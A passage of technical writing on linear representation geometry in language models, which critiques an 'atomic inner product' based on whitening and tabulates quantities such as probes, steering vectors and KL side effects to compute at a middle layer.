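Park and colleagues used this same algebra for mutually separable concepts, but here the vectors come from the activations, and the method uses no word pairs or causal assumptions. Hu and colleagues justify the convention of equal length by noting that the atoms are numbered in an arbitrary order, although atoms could still differ in length for other reasons. They want many more atoms than the model has dimensions, so they settle for approximate orthogonality.

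Since D is unknown, they estimate S as the inverse of E[kkᵀ], the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 activations k from Wikipedia at each layer. But when k = Dz for coefficients z, this average is D·E[zzᵀ]·Dᵀ, which is proportional to DDᵀ only if the average product of any two different coefficients is zero. Coefficients that are never negative satisfy this only if no two atoms are ever active together. The estimate is therefore approximate, and it gets worse as more atoms combine in a single activation.

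To test the atomic inner product, Hu and colleagues measured the angles between the activations of 128 named entities in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama and Gemma 2 models. With the dot product, the angles were centred far from 90 degrees at every layer, and with the atomic inner product they were centred close to 90. They take this as evidence that the atomic inner product captures the underlying geometry.

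Whitening makes unrelated token vectors nearly orthogonal, and it would do the same to almost any activations. If the test activations follow the same distribution as those used for the estimate, two independent activations have an average inner product below 1 under (E[kkᵀ])⁻¹, while their average squared length equals the model's width, 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. The test shows that the procedure removes the shared mean and the strongest directions, as intended, but not that the remaining angles are meaningful.

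The atomic inner product is more useful for checking whether a hidden activation's decomposition is unique. Hu and colleagues prove that if atoms are scaled to equal length and no two have a cosine above 1/(2K − 1) in absolute value, an activation made of at most K atoms has only one such decomposition. For K = 5, the limit is 1/9, so the atoms must be orthogonal or close to it for the guarantee to apply.

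The covariance of the activations describes which hidden vectors occur, while the pullback matrix describes how changes to those vectors affect the output. A rogue dimension can have very large variance and almost no influence on the next word, so the same direction can rank very differently under the two matrices.

### What to compute at a middle layer

Some quantities need no inner product, and others are safe only if the researcher states which one they use:

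| Purpose | What to compute | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | A linear probe trained at that layer | New test texts, since the probe can overfit |
| Predicting the effect of a small change δ on a concept's log-odds | γ_WᵀJδ | One text and a small step |
| Finding a steering vector cheaply | The difference between the average activations of two groups of texts | Use at the same layer, and check the output at each strength |
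| Measuring side effects | The KL divergence between the outputs with and without steering | A range of ordinary texts, not only the target ones |
| Comparing two steering vectors | Their cosine under the pullback matrix or the inverse activation covariance | The same layer, a named matrix and a baseline of unrelated vectors |

The second row takes little compute, because one backward pass through the later layers gives Jᵀγ_W, and its dot product with any δ predicts the change. Distances and cosines under the plain dot product carry over less well from one model to another. Picozzi had ten models rank the same pairs of texts by distance. The average rank agreement between models was 0.88 for distances between predictions, but only 0.62 for distances between mid-layer activations.

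The vector Σ⁻¹γ_W can also be tried as a steering vector at a late layer, where the remaining layers may change it little. To check how well this approximation holds for a given text, one can compare the log-odds shift predicted by γ_WᵀJδ with the shift predicted by the last-layer formula.
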